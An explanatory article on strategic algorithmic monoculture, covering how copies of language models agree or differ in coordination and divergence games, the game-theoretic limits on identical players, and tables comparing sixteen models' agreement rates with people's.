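# Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture: Why Copies of a Language Model Give the Same Answers Even When Told to Differ

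## What is strategic algorithmic monoculture?

Strategic algorithmic monoculture is the adjustment AI agents make to how similar their choices are in response to an incentive. Suppose two copies of the same language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are each asked to name any city in the world. Each is told that another model is choosing a city at the same time, and that there will be a reward only if the two names differ. Neither copy can see the other's answer or communicate with it. The world has thousands of cities, so two players who picked at random would almost never name the same one.

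In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, economists and computer scientists at Pennsylvania State University, ran a game that rewards players for giving different answers. Across twelve topics, including cities, colors and flowers, copies of a language model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with about 4% for people. The researchers also ran a game that rewards matching answers and a version with no partner. Comparing the three shows how similar the answers are without a reward for matching or differing, and how much that similarity changes when there is one.

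### Sampling, temperature and copies

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, called sampling, a model can give different answers to the same question.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. The model first gives every candidate *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns scores into probabilities with the formula

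*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose, to keep things small, that a model knows three cities and that at a temperature of 1 it gives Paris 60%, Tokyo 30% and Lima 10%. Two independent draws will then name the same city 46% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 Paris rises to 78% and the draws match 65% of the time. At a temperature of 2 Paris falls to 47% and the matches fall to 37%. Close to zero, the answer is Paris every time. The order of the cities never changes, though: Paris stays the likeliest answer however high the temperature goes.

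Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. They also pick each word of that reasoning partly by chance, so two runs can differ early on and still both answer Paris.

A copy here means a separate run of the same model. Ballestero's team sampled every response independently, with no shared memory or context. Two copies given the same prompt are therefore two draws from the same distribution. If one city has most of the probability, the copies will usually match, whether or not matching is the goal.

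### Focal points

The study of how people match without communicating goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Schelling's simplest game, two players each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. This is a coordination game, which rewards players for choosing the same option. The payoffs favor neither side, so players who ignored the words could only choose at random and would win half the time. People do much better than that because most name heads.

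Schelling also asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. They converged on noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that players choose because each expects it to stand out to the others.

Which answer stands out depends on who is playing. Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, put the New York question to an American online panel more than four decades later. Among those who only had to match, noon was still popular, at 48%, but nobody named Grand Central, and 48% chose Times Square.

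If the coin game is reversed, so that the players win only if they name different sides, it becomes a divergence game. A player who ignores the labels can't tell it from the first game, because in both, two of the four outcomes win and two lose. But players who use the labels can both see that heads stands out, which helps them choose the same side and doesn't help them decide who should take tails. Ballestero and colleagues point out that the players would need an asymmetric cue, something that is true of one of them and not the other.

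Even a very slight cue can help players choose different options. *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (Camerer, 1997) describes an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which two players earned something only if one chose A and the other chose B, with the larger share going to whoever chose B. When they moved at the same time, both usually chose B (62% and 65% of the time), and at those frequencies they would choose different options only 46% of the time. In another condition, the players knew that one of them moved first, but the second could not see the first's move. First movers then chose B 88% of the time and second movers chose A 70% of the time, so they would choose different options about 65% of the time. Two copies of a model with the same prompt and no order of play lack even this cue.

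### Primary, secondary and Schelling salience

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's informal questions in a controlled experiment and distinguished three ways people's answers can match. A question about dates illustrates all three.

Primary salience is the tendency of an option to come to mind when nothing is at stake. For example, a person asked to write down any day of the year may well write their own birthday. Two people answering this way choose the same day only if it happens to occur to both.

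Secondary salience depends on what a player believes is salient to someone else. For example, a player who wants to match a friend's answer might write the friend's birthday, expecting the friend to think of that date. Players can also reason about what others expect others to choose. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers picked the prettiest faces and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A clever entrant would try to guess what average opinion expected average opinion to be. Camerer reports that most players reason only one or two steps ahead in number-guessing games based on Keynes's contest.

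An option has Schelling salience when it seems, in the definition by Mehta and colleagues, "obvious or natural to people who are looking for ways of solving" a coordination problem. New Year's Day has it because, although hardly anyone thinks of that date first, it stands out equally to both players, and each can see that it does. Birthdays don't have it, since two friends could each sensibly write down the other's birthday and end up with different dates.

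People matched surprisingly often given how little they had to go on. In the matching games Camerer describes, 87% of subjects chose heads, so two players picked at random would agree about 77% of the time. Two-thirds named a rose when asked to match on a flower, 59% chose red for a color, and 50% chose John for a boy's name. When asked for a number, 40% picked 1, even though they had infinitely many to choose from.

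When 88 subjects named a favorite day of the year, they produced 75 different dates, and the most popular, Christmas, had 6%. When subjects were trying to match, 44% wrote Christmas, so they were doing more than reporting the first date that occurred to them. It is harder to tell whether they relied on secondary or Schelling salience, because Christmas is both a day one might expect others to think of and a fairly natural solution to the matching problem. The two can be clearly distinguished only when players converge on an answer that few would have named, or expected others to name, without the prize.

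### How people diverge

Mehta's team did not study games that reward differing. Heath and colleagues studied divergence in fashion, asking why a gang wears blue when its rival wears red, or why the children of crew-cut soldiers all grew their hair long. In these cases people differ from one group while matching another, which the researchers call coordinated divergence.

They told 136 participants that 80% of a population belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority, and gave them 13 questions. Each participant had one of four goals:

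| Condition | Goal | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Match a member of the majority, as a member of it | 25.8% |
| Coordinate | Match a majority member and differ from a minority member, as part of the majority | 25.5% |
| Diverge | Match a minority member and differ from a majority member, as part of the minority | 15.8% |
| Idiosyncratic | Differ from a majority member | 82.1% |

The scoring is stricter than the goals suggest because the researchers checked each answer against two randomly drawn participants. The Schelling figure is therefore the chance that three people all give the same answer, so it cannot be compared with the results from Mehta's experiment.

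Participants in the Diverge condition had the hardest task because they needed a second focal point, different from the majority's. One rule of thumb was to choose the next most salient option. Asked to name a president, most majority players who only had to match chose George Washington, while the minority leaned weakly towards Abraham Lincoln, at 26%. Another rule was to choose the opposite of the majority's choice. When shown an election's first-round results and asked to vote in the second round, the majority chose the front-runner and 40% of the minority chose the candidate who had come last. The two rules often lead to different answers, which Heath's team blame for the low success rate.

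Participants whose only goal was to be different proposed meeting at Zabar's deli or at 3:22 in the afternoon, and the researchers conclude that being unique is "basically a trivial problem." But they scored these participants against people who were trying to match and were therefore predictable. In a true divergence game, the other player is also trying to be different. On the president question, which offered a short list, 63% of the participants who only had to differ picked the obscure James Buchanan. That worked well against a majority who picked Washington, but two of these participants playing each other would both have picked Buchanan roughly two times in five. Picking the obscure name is itself a rather obvious idea. Open questions allow many more answers, which is presumably why nobody else in the experiment suggested 3:22.

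Ballestero and colleagues borrow the term "coordinated divergence" for a simpler situation than Heath's. Theirs has no groups, just two players who are rewarded if their answers differ. "Divergence game" is a less confusing name for this, and game theorists also call it anti-coordination.

### Primary and strategic monoculture

The phrase "algorithmic monoculture" comes from the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who used it in 2021 to describe many decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, relying on the same algorithm. The term also covers the use of different algorithms whose outputs are very similar.

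Ballestero and colleagues divide algorithmic monoculture into two kinds, following the salience types. Primary monoculture is how similar the agents' choices are when nothing rewards matching or differing. They measure it with a bare request, "Please name any city in the world," and count how often two independent answers agree. Strategic monoculture is how agents adjust that similarity in response to incentives. It appears as the difference between the agreement rate under the bare request and the rate when a reward depends on matching or differing.

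Strategic monoculture has two parts, again by analogy with people. In secondary monoculture, a model would base its answer on an estimate of what the other model is inclined to say. In Schelling monoculture, it would choose an option that stands out as a solution. The experiment does not measure the two separately. However, the number 1 rose from 5.8% of the models' answers under the bare request to 78.8% when their answers had to match, which hints at Schelling monoculture.

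Although "monoculture" suggests sameness, strategic monoculture includes both converging when matching is rewarded and spreading out when differing is rewarded. "Strategic" has its game-theoretic meaning, that a player's best choice depends on what the other player does. The term does not imply that the copies communicate, which they could not do in these experiments, or that they collude, which would mean working together at someone else's expense. In a divergence game, both players want the same outcome and no third party loses by it. Ballestero's team acknowledge that similar choices can make collusion easier in some markets, but this is a possible consequence, not part of the definition.

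The "incentive" for a language model is only a mention of a reward in the prompt. The model receives nothing, and the researchers rely on its training to follow instructions. The prompts for matching and for differing also include the sentence "Think thoroughly before you answer," which the bare request lacks. Some of the gap between the bare request and the other two could therefore come from the extra thinking rather than the reward. The comparison between matching and differing is cleaner, because those two prompts are identical except for the words that set the goal.

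A model can respond strongly to an incentive and still fail often. Suppose a model's copies agree 60% of the time under the bare request and 30% of the time when told to differ. The incentive has halved their agreement, which is a large strategic effect, but they still lose the divergence game in 30% of rounds. Another model's copies might agree only 5% of the time in both cases, and they would win nearly every round without responding to the incentive at all.

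## How well can identical players do in theory?

Two identical players can match every time by always giving the same answer. They cannot be sure of differing unless something distinguishes them, but they can differ almost every time by choosing at random from many options.

Ballestero and colleagues define the coordination and divergence games with *n* options that have the same names for both players. In either game, each player gets 1 if the pair succeeds and 0 if it fails.

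A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. If the players don't randomize, the coordination game has *n* equilibria, one for each option, and the divergence game has *n*(*n* − 1), one for each way of assigning the players different options. With five options, the coordination game has 5 equilibria and the divergence game has 20. All of these equilibria have the same payoff, so players have no payoff-based reason to aim for one over another. Players who ignore the options' names and would act the same whether or not they were player 1 must choose each option with probability 1/*n*.

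A player who chooses uniformly matches the other player with probability 1/*n*, whatever the other player does. This guarantees an average payoff of 1/*n* in the coordination game and (*n* − 1)/*n* in the divergence game. No strategy guarantees more, because the other player might choose uniformly, and then the probability of a match is 1/*n* regardless of what the first player does.

With two options, both guarantees are 50%. With 100 options, they are 1% for matching and 99% for differing, so differing is much easier in theory, and one player who randomizes well is enough to win nearly every time. People and language models beat the 1/*n* guarantee at matching because they pay attention to the options' names, but in a divergence game this can make them do worse than choosing at random.

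### The agreement rate

Suppose the first player chooses option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the second chooses it with probability *q*ᵢ, and the two choose independently. They will both choose option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. Adding this up over all the options gives the agreement rate:

*A* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

This sum is the inner product of the two distributions. The average payoff is *A* in the coordination game and 1 − *A* in the divergence game.

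Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same distribution over answers, so their self-agreement rate is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ², the sum of the squared probabilities. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its copies agree with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so they would win the coordination game 66% of the time and the divergence game 34% of the time. If they chose uniformly among the three answers, they would win the divergence game 67% of the time.

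Copies can't do better than that, as one can see by rewriting the sum:

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² = 1/*n* + Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*)².

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when every option has probability 1/*n*. The lowest possible self-agreement rate is therefore 1/*n*.

In the example, nearly all of the agreement comes from the most common answer. If the model spread the other 20% over thousands of answers instead of two, its copies would still agree 64% of the time. So a model may occasionally name thousands of different cities and still do badly at divergence. To get self-agreement below 5%, it can't give any answer more than about 22% of the time.

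Two different models can agree less than 1/*n* of the time. If a second model gives the same three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it agrees with the first only 17% of the time, although each agrees with its own copies 66% of the time. If the two models have no answers in common, they never agree.

A deterministic model, at the other extreme, always gives the same answer to the same prompt. One option has probability 1, so the self-agreement rate is 1, and the copies always win the coordination game and always lose the divergence game. Ballestero and colleagues state this for two users who deploy the same deterministic algorithm with the same message. Either user could avoid a guaranteed match, for example by using another model, raising the temperature, or adding a random number to the prompt.

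Experimenters usually see a sample of answers, not the probabilities behind them. Ballestero's team collected 50 responses from each model for each question and goal, and calculated how often two of them matched, without pairing any response with itself. This matters when agreement is low, because including self-pairs would give 50 different answers an agreement rate of 2% instead of zero.

### What random choice would score in the main experiment

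The twelve questions in the main experiment asked for a month, a letter of the alphabet, an athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a color, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a positive number and a character trait. Suppose that players chose uniformly among the 12 months, among the 26 letters, and among 100 options for each of the other ten topics. They would agree 8.3% of the time on months, 3.8% on letters and 1% on everything else. The average is

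(1/12 + 1/26 + 10 × 1/100) / 12 ≈ 1.8%.

This is a rough calculation, not a result from the experiment, and the figure of 100 options is a guess. With 50 options per topic the average would be 2.7%, and with 1,000 it would be 1.1%. Ballestero's team measured 27% for copies told to differ, about ten times the highest of these figures, and 3.5% for humans, which is fairly close to that highest figure. Players choosing uniformly at random would agree 27% of the time only if they had fewer than four options.

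### Why a coin toss is the best that twins can do

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which all players receive the same payoff, as they do in a divergence game. Its example has two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place.

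If both taxis have to use the same strategy, the best one is to toss a fair coin. They then split up half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5. If one always went home and the other always went to work, the payoff would be 2, but identical taxis have no way to decide which goes where.

The coin toss is a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi is tossing a fair coin, the other can't change the odds. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if all the players share a strategy, and no small change made by all of them together would improve the payoff, then no single player can gain by any change, however large. Roughly, this is because if one player could gain by switching to another strategy, all of them could gain by moving slightly towards it.

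The taxis can do better if they change in opposite directions. Suppose one goes home 60% of the time and the other 40%. They then split up 52% of the time instead of 50%. At 90% and 10%, they split up 82% of the time. For a broad class of games, the researchers prove that an optimal shared strategy can be improved in this way exactly when it involves randomizing.

Identical players sometimes do better by not trying to differ. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots get a reward of 1 if they all choose action *a*, and very slightly more if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only 39% of the time, and they would get nothing the rest of the time. They should all choose *a* instead, which guarantees a reward of 1.

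Training identical players together doesn't necessarily help them do better than tossing coins. In *The Symmetry Trap*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study agents that learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust an agent's parameters in the direction that improves its payoff. They prove that in symmetric games that reward players for acting differently, agents that start with identical parameters stay identical and converge to the one equilibrium in which they all randomize in the same way.

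In the taxi example, if both go to work 80% of the time, each would do better by going less often, so both cut back by the same amount. They keep cutting back until both reach 50%, where neither would gain by changing its rate alone. This point is a saddle, like a mountain pass. The taxis' payoff is highest there if their rates change together, and lowest there if their rates change in opposite directions. A difference between the agents could move them away from this point, though Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold below which differences in architecture are too small to help.

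The theorem is about agents that are still learning, so it doesn't explain why copies of a finished language model, whose parameters are fixed, name the same city. In the taxi game, the learners in the theorem end up choosing uniformly, which is the best identical players can do without help. The copies in Ballestero's experiment did much worse.

### More than two players

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, extend the analysis to *N* agents who each choose one of *K* targets, where *K* is at least *N*. If the agents choose uniformly, the first can take any target. The second has to avoid one target, which it does with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third has to avoid two, and so on. The probability that all of them choose different targets is

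(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If each agent picks a target uniformly at random, the chance that they all pick different targets is calculated in the same way as the chance that no two people in a room share a birthday. Yuan and colleagues prove that no other shared distribution does better. This limit depends only on the numbers of agents and targets, so it holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the agents choose independently from the same distribution.

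In one of their tests, two agents have to collect eight balls from a table. At each step both reach for a ball at the same time, and if they reach for the same one, neither gets it. The chance of success on the first step is at most 7/8. The agents need at least four steps, with eight, six, four and then two balls left, so their chance of finishing without a collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

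The last step hurts most, because with two balls left the agents are back to tossing coins.

However, the test allows ten steps, and the few spare steps make a big difference. Based on the same four probabilities, two agents choosing uniformly among the remaining balls would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. The limit on identical agents therefore matters little in this test, and agents that often run out of steps must be favoring the same balls.

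Larger teams have a much harder time choosing different targets. Eight agents choosing among eight targets will all differ only 0.24% of the time, at best. Ten agents need about 430 targets to have a 90% chance of all differing. However, any number of agents can always match if they all choose the same target with probability 1.

### Players with different distributions

To describe agents that are similar but not identical, Yuan and colleagues use the total variation distance, δ. This is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one agent's distribution into the other's. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no target in common. What remains, 1 − δ, is their overlap. For two agents, the agreement rate must satisfy

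(1 − δ)²/*K* ≤ *A* ≤ 1 − δ.

The upper limit holds because two agents can't both choose a target more often than the one less likely to choose it does. The lower limit holds because spreading the overlap over many targets makes matches rarer but can't eliminate them. The two models in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, have an overlap of 0.3 and a distance of 0.7. They must therefore agree between 3% and 30% of the time, and the actual rate is 17%.

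In a larger team, the most different pair of agents limits the chance that all of them match, and the most similar pair limits the chance that all of them differ. Agents can be certain to differ only if every pair has a distance of 1. They can be certain to match only if every pair has a distance of 0, but that isn't enough, since two agents who both choose uniformly at random have identical distributions and rarely match.

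This is a problem for a team that has to split up for some targets and meet at others. Making the agents permanently different would help them split up but ruin their ability to meet. They need to adjust how far apart they are at each step, depending on the target.

### What can break the symmetry

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in networks of identical processors. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, studied how such a network could choose a leader, so that one processor ends in a "leader" state and all the others end in a "non-leader" state. She proved that no deterministic program can do this on rings of every size.

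Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarize her argument with a ring of four processors. Processors on opposite sides start in the same state and receive the same messages, so they move to the same next state at every step. If one ever declares itself the leader, the one opposite does so at the same moment.

These processors can communicate, but it doesn't help them. Two deterministic copies of a language model would have the same problem if they exchanged messages simultaneously, because each would send and receive the same proposal. Taking turns would help, but only because one copy would go first.

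In a related problem that is even closer to the divergence game, identical processes have to pick identifiers that are all different. Blanchard and Guerraoui note in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* that computer scientists have known since Angluin's work that this takes something extra, such as an asymmetric network or independent random bits.

Itai and Rodeh give each processor its own random numbers. In their simplest method, each remaining processor volunteers with a probability of one divided by the number remaining. If exactly one volunteers, it becomes the leader. If several do, only they stay in, and if none do, they all try again. In large rings this takes about 2.44 rounds on average. Chance works so well here because the processors can count the volunteers and repeat the process. Players in a one-shot divergence game can't check for a collision and try again.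 Aspnes notes in the lecture chapter *Leader election* that even in a ring, no deadline guarantees success, because the processors might keep making the same random choices.

Different inputs can also make identical agents act differently, and these may arise during play. Once two agents have taken different balls, each remembers a different choice. They could then avoid collisions by following a rule such as "whoever took the ball nearer the top of the list takes the higher one again". The figure of 0.27 assumes that they don't use this information. If they did, they would clear the table in four steps with probability 7/8, because they could collide only on the first step.

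Roles can remove even that risk if the agents also share a rule for using them. If the agents are numbered 1 and 2, and both know that agent 1 takes the first ball on the list and agent 2 takes the second, they differ every time without any randomness. But Yuan and colleagues found that agents called Leader and Follower still collided, because the labels didn't determine which agent should take which ball. The agents would also need to read the list in the same order or share another way of ordering the balls.

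An outside source of chance can also coordinate the players' randomness. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea behind correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a private signal from the source and acts on it, and the signals may be related. The players are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by departing from the action their signal indicates, given what they can infer from it about the others' signals. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic sees red, and neither side wants to disobey.

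In a divergence game, the outside source could draw two different cities at random and tell each player one of them. If both players name the city they were given, they never match. Each player, taken alone, is still equally likely to name any city, so their distributions are identical and the distance between them is zero. This doesn't contradict the limits that Yuan and colleagues prove, because those limits assume that the agents choose independently.

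The signals have to be different, because two copies that applied the same rule to the same random number would choose the same city every time.

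## Do copies of a model agree more than people do?

In all three arms of the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two copies of a language model gave the same answer more often than two people did. The copies had no roles, order of play or private signals to set them apart, so their similarity helped them when the goal was to match and hurt them when the goal was to differ. Two different models agreed less often than two copies but more often than two people.

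### How the experiment worked

The researchers adapted the experiment in which Mehta and colleagues compared people's answers with and without a reward for matching. They wrote their own questions, added a condition that rewarded differing, and put the same questions to language models. On 21 November 2025, before they had any data, they registered two main predictions, that models would be better than people at matching but worse at differing.

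All twelve questions were open-ended. The order of a list of options could have affected the answers, because language models tend to favor options near the top. When Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models shuffled lists in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, the models often chose the first option, on the grounds that another model would probably do the same. That doesn't work if the other model sees a different order.

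The picking arm used only a request to name something, such as any city in the world. The coordination arm used the prompt that rewards matching, and the divergence arm used the prompt that rewards differing.

The researchers tested sixteen models from seven developers. They put each question to each model 50 times in each arm, for a total of 3 × 16 × 50 × 12 = 28,800 answers. They used each model's default or recommended temperature, which was 1 for half the models and 0.5 for the rest.

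The 301 human participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. All were in the United States and fluent in English. Each took part in only one arm (105 in picking, 99 in coordination and 97 in divergence), passed a comprehension quiz, and answered all twelve questions in random order, usually in four or five minutes.

Everyone received $1 and could win a $1 bonus. In the two games, the researchers drew one question at random, which was the one about diseases. They paid the bonus to people who had matched a random partner on it, or had avoided matching, depending on the arm. In the picking arm, anyone whose answers were all valid had a 50% chance of the bonus.

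People who take online surveys sometimes get a chatbot to answer for them, which would have ruined the comparison between people and models. To discourage this, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, hid instructions in the page, and warned participants who switched to another browser tab. Most participants never switched tabs, and many switched once, perhaps to copy their Prolific ID.

The researchers cleaned the answers before counting matches, so that "NYC" and "New York" would count as the same city. They removed accents and capitalization, corrected spelling by hand, and used GPT-5 to merge plurals, abbreviations and alternative names. About 4% of the models' answers were not in the requested format. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to interpret about half of these and dropped the rest.

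### How often they agreed

| Pair | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

These are averages over the twelve questions. The second row also averages over the 16 models, and the third over the 120 pairs of models. Both registered predictions were correct.

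The picking column, which measures primary monoculture, shows that two copies with no reason to agree did so four times as often as two people. The copies also agreed more often than people who were trying to match.

People and models both responded to the goal. When the goal was to match, agreement more than doubled among people. It rose by 14 percentage points among copies, which had less room to improve. When the goal was to differ, agreement fell by about half among copies and by about three quarters among both people and pairs of different models. Pairs of different models still agreed more than twice as often as people did because they started from a much higher rate.

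In the divergence game, pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy of itself raises the success rate from 73% to 91%, which removes about two-thirds of the collisions. In the coordination game, the same change lowers the success rate from 72% to 53%.

Aharon's team made a similar comparison with short lists of options. Their human results came from an older experiment with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They multiplied each agreement rate by the number of options, so that choosing uniformly at random would score 1.

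| | Amsterdam, picking | Amsterdam, matching | Nottingham, picking | Nottingham, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

With no incentive to match, people agreed little more often than by chance, while the models agreed far more often. When everyone was trying to match, people and models agreed at nearly the same rate, and the Qwen models did slightly worse than the people in Nottingham. A mixed group of seven models from three families did clearly worse than the people in Nottingham. The models' high agreement without any incentive is therefore a more robust finding than their advantage at matching. Aharon and colleagues did not test a game that rewards differing.

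One of the Nottingham questions offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People agreed 29% of the time when picking. When trying to match, they overwhelmingly chose money and agreed 87% of the time. The models agreed 56% of the time when picking and 54% when trying to match, and their most common choice when trying to match was chocolate.

### Differences between models

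The averages in Ballestero's experiment hide large differences between models. In this table each model plays against its own copies:

| Model | Classed as a reasoning model | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 37% | 65% | 12% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | Yes | 27% | 39% | 12% |
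| o4-mini | Yes | 57% | 77% | 14% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | Yes | 35% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | Yes | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 45% | 70% | 23% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | Yes | 59% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 71% | 66% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | No | 69% | 65% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 68% | 81% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | No | 54% | 74% | 39% |
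| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 66% | 75% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 92% | 92% | 93% |

In every arm, every model agreed with its copies more often than people agreed with each other. All but one of these 48 differences were statistically significant, the exception being DeepSeek Llama 8B's in the coordination arm. DeepSeek-R1, the model best at differing, still matched its copies about three times as often as people matched each other.

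Gemma 3, a Google model, hardly responded to the goal. When told to differ, its copies agreed 93% of the time, and on at least four of the twelve topics they all gave the same answer. Without Gemma, average agreement between copies in the divergence arm drops from 27% to 23%, but most of the gap with people remains.

Copies of three models agreed less when asked to match than when simply picking. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 89% to 79%, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 71% to 66%, and Phi-4 from 69% to 65%. All three wrote almost no reasoning when picking and thousands of sentences when asked to match. Longer texts give two runs more chances to diverge, which may be why they agreed less. But Llama 3.3 also went from no reasoning to about 2,000 sentences, and its agreement rose from 68% to 81%.

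Claude Sonnet 4 also had little room to improve because it was already so consistent in the picking arm. It averaged 1.58 different answers per topic in 50 tries, so it gave the same answer every time on at least five topics.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, as a group agreed less than the other models in the picking and divergence arms and about equally in the coordination arm. In the divergence arm, their average agreement rate was 24%, compared with 34% for the other models.

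That comparison probably understates the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers count Gemma as a reasoning model, but it wrote only 119 sentences of reasoning across about 600 answers in the divergence arm. Without Gemma, the reasoning models average 17%, and each collided less often than any non-reasoning model.

The two groups of models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not have been the cause. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Phi-4, which had a divergence rate of 28%, and its reasoning version, which had a rate of 24%. When Aharon's team varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss models reasoned, they found no clear evidence that more reasoning improved matching, and sometimes it made matching worse.

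Pairs of models that gave similar answers in the picking arm also tended to agree more in the other two arms. Compared with the picking arm, almost every pair agreed more often when matching was rewarded, and all but one agreed less often when differing was rewarded. But when a model plays its own copies, its picking rate is a poor guide to how well they will differ. Across the 16 models, the correlation between the picking and divergence rates in the table is about 0.6, or about 0.4 without Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma had nearly the same picking rate, but in the divergence arm Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 26% while Gemma stayed at 93%.

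### What people and models answered

Toyota made up 92.1% of the models' answers in the picking arm when the question was to name a car manufacturer, which left little room for an incentive to raise agreement. Its share in the coordination arm was 97.8%. People's most common answer was Ford, which rose from 28.6% to 47%.

On other questions, the models changed their answers to suit the game. Their most common number was 7 in the picking arm, at 37.2%, but 1 in the coordination arm. The letter E rose from 7.8% of answers in the picking arm to 50.1% in the coordination arm. Ballestero's team point out that E is the most common letter in English text, which makes it a sensible answer to coordinate on even though it was not the models' usual choice.

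A was as sensible a meeting point as E and got 46.3% of the answers. A split like this can explain why copies match so much more often than different models do. If half of the models always said E and the other half always said A, each would match its own copies every time but a randomly chosen different model only about half the time.

Different models match each other more often than people do on average, but not on every question. People matched more often on letters because 73% of them wrote A. Based on the most common answers, two people matched about 53% of the time, and two answers drawn from all the models' responses would match about 47% of the time. On diseases, the rate was about 28% for people, half of whom wrote cancer, and 20% for the models, which split between influenza, diabetes and several others.

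Trying to match seems to have backfired when the topic was athletes. In the picking arm, where the models were simply asked for an athlete, they named LeBron James 67.6% of the time. In the coordination arm, his share fell to 37%, while Lionel Messi's rose to 33.5% and Cristiano Ronaldo and Michael Jordan each got about 13%. The chance that two answers drawn from all the models' responses would match fell from about 48% to about 29%. The models had several reasonable candidates for the most famous athlete in the world and did not settle on the same one.

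People and models also converged on different answers. When asked for a city, half of the people trying to match wrote New York, while 53.3% of the models' answers were Paris. A person and a model trying to match each other on this question would succeed about 26% of the time, less often than two people or two models would. When asked for a month, people most often answered November (36%), an obvious choice because they took the survey on 24 November. The models' prompt did not mention the date, and 51% of their answers were January.

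Ballestero's team also counted how many different answers each group gave, but the two averages they published for people were probably swapped. In samples of 50 people, they report an average of 31.75 different answers per topic in the picking arm and 19.50 in the divergence arm. But in the picking arm, the five most common answers to each question made up so many of the responses that the average could be at most about 22.

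This matters because the researchers conclude that some of the best models varied their answers nearly as much as people did when told to differ. If the figures are swapped, people told to differ gave about 32 different answers, and o4-mini, the most varied model, gave about 24. The agreement rates do not depend on these counts.

### Collisions in a larger group

Copies did diverge when asked to. Their agreement fell from 58% to 27%, so 73% of pairs succeeded, and if only two agents are involved this may be good enough. With more agents, the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten agents form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and multiplying this by the agreement rate gives the average number of pairs that will collide:

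| Ten agents told to differ | Agreement rate | Colliding pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | about 2 |
| Different models | 9% | about 4 |
| Copies of DeepSeek-R1 | 11% | about 5 |
| Copies of an average model | 27% | about 12 |
| Copies of Gemma 3 | 93% | about 42 |

If ten copies of an average model were not told to differ, about 26 of the 45 pairs would give the same answer, so telling them to differ prevents more than half of these matches.

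The number of colliding pairs can be larger than the number of agents that need to change their answer. If five of the ten agents name Tokyo and the other five each name a different city, there are ten colliding pairs, but only four agents need to change their answer to remove all the collisions.

The chance that all ten agents give different answers depends on the whole distribution of their answers, so the agreement rate alone does not determine it. Suppose a model's copies give one answer 52% of the time and otherwise never repeat an answer. Two copies would agree 27% of the time and differ 73% of the time, yet ten copies would all differ less than 1% of the time. If people gave one answer 20% of the time and otherwise never repeated an answer, two people would agree 4% of the time, and ten would all differ about 38% of the time.

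### Is the comparison with people fair?

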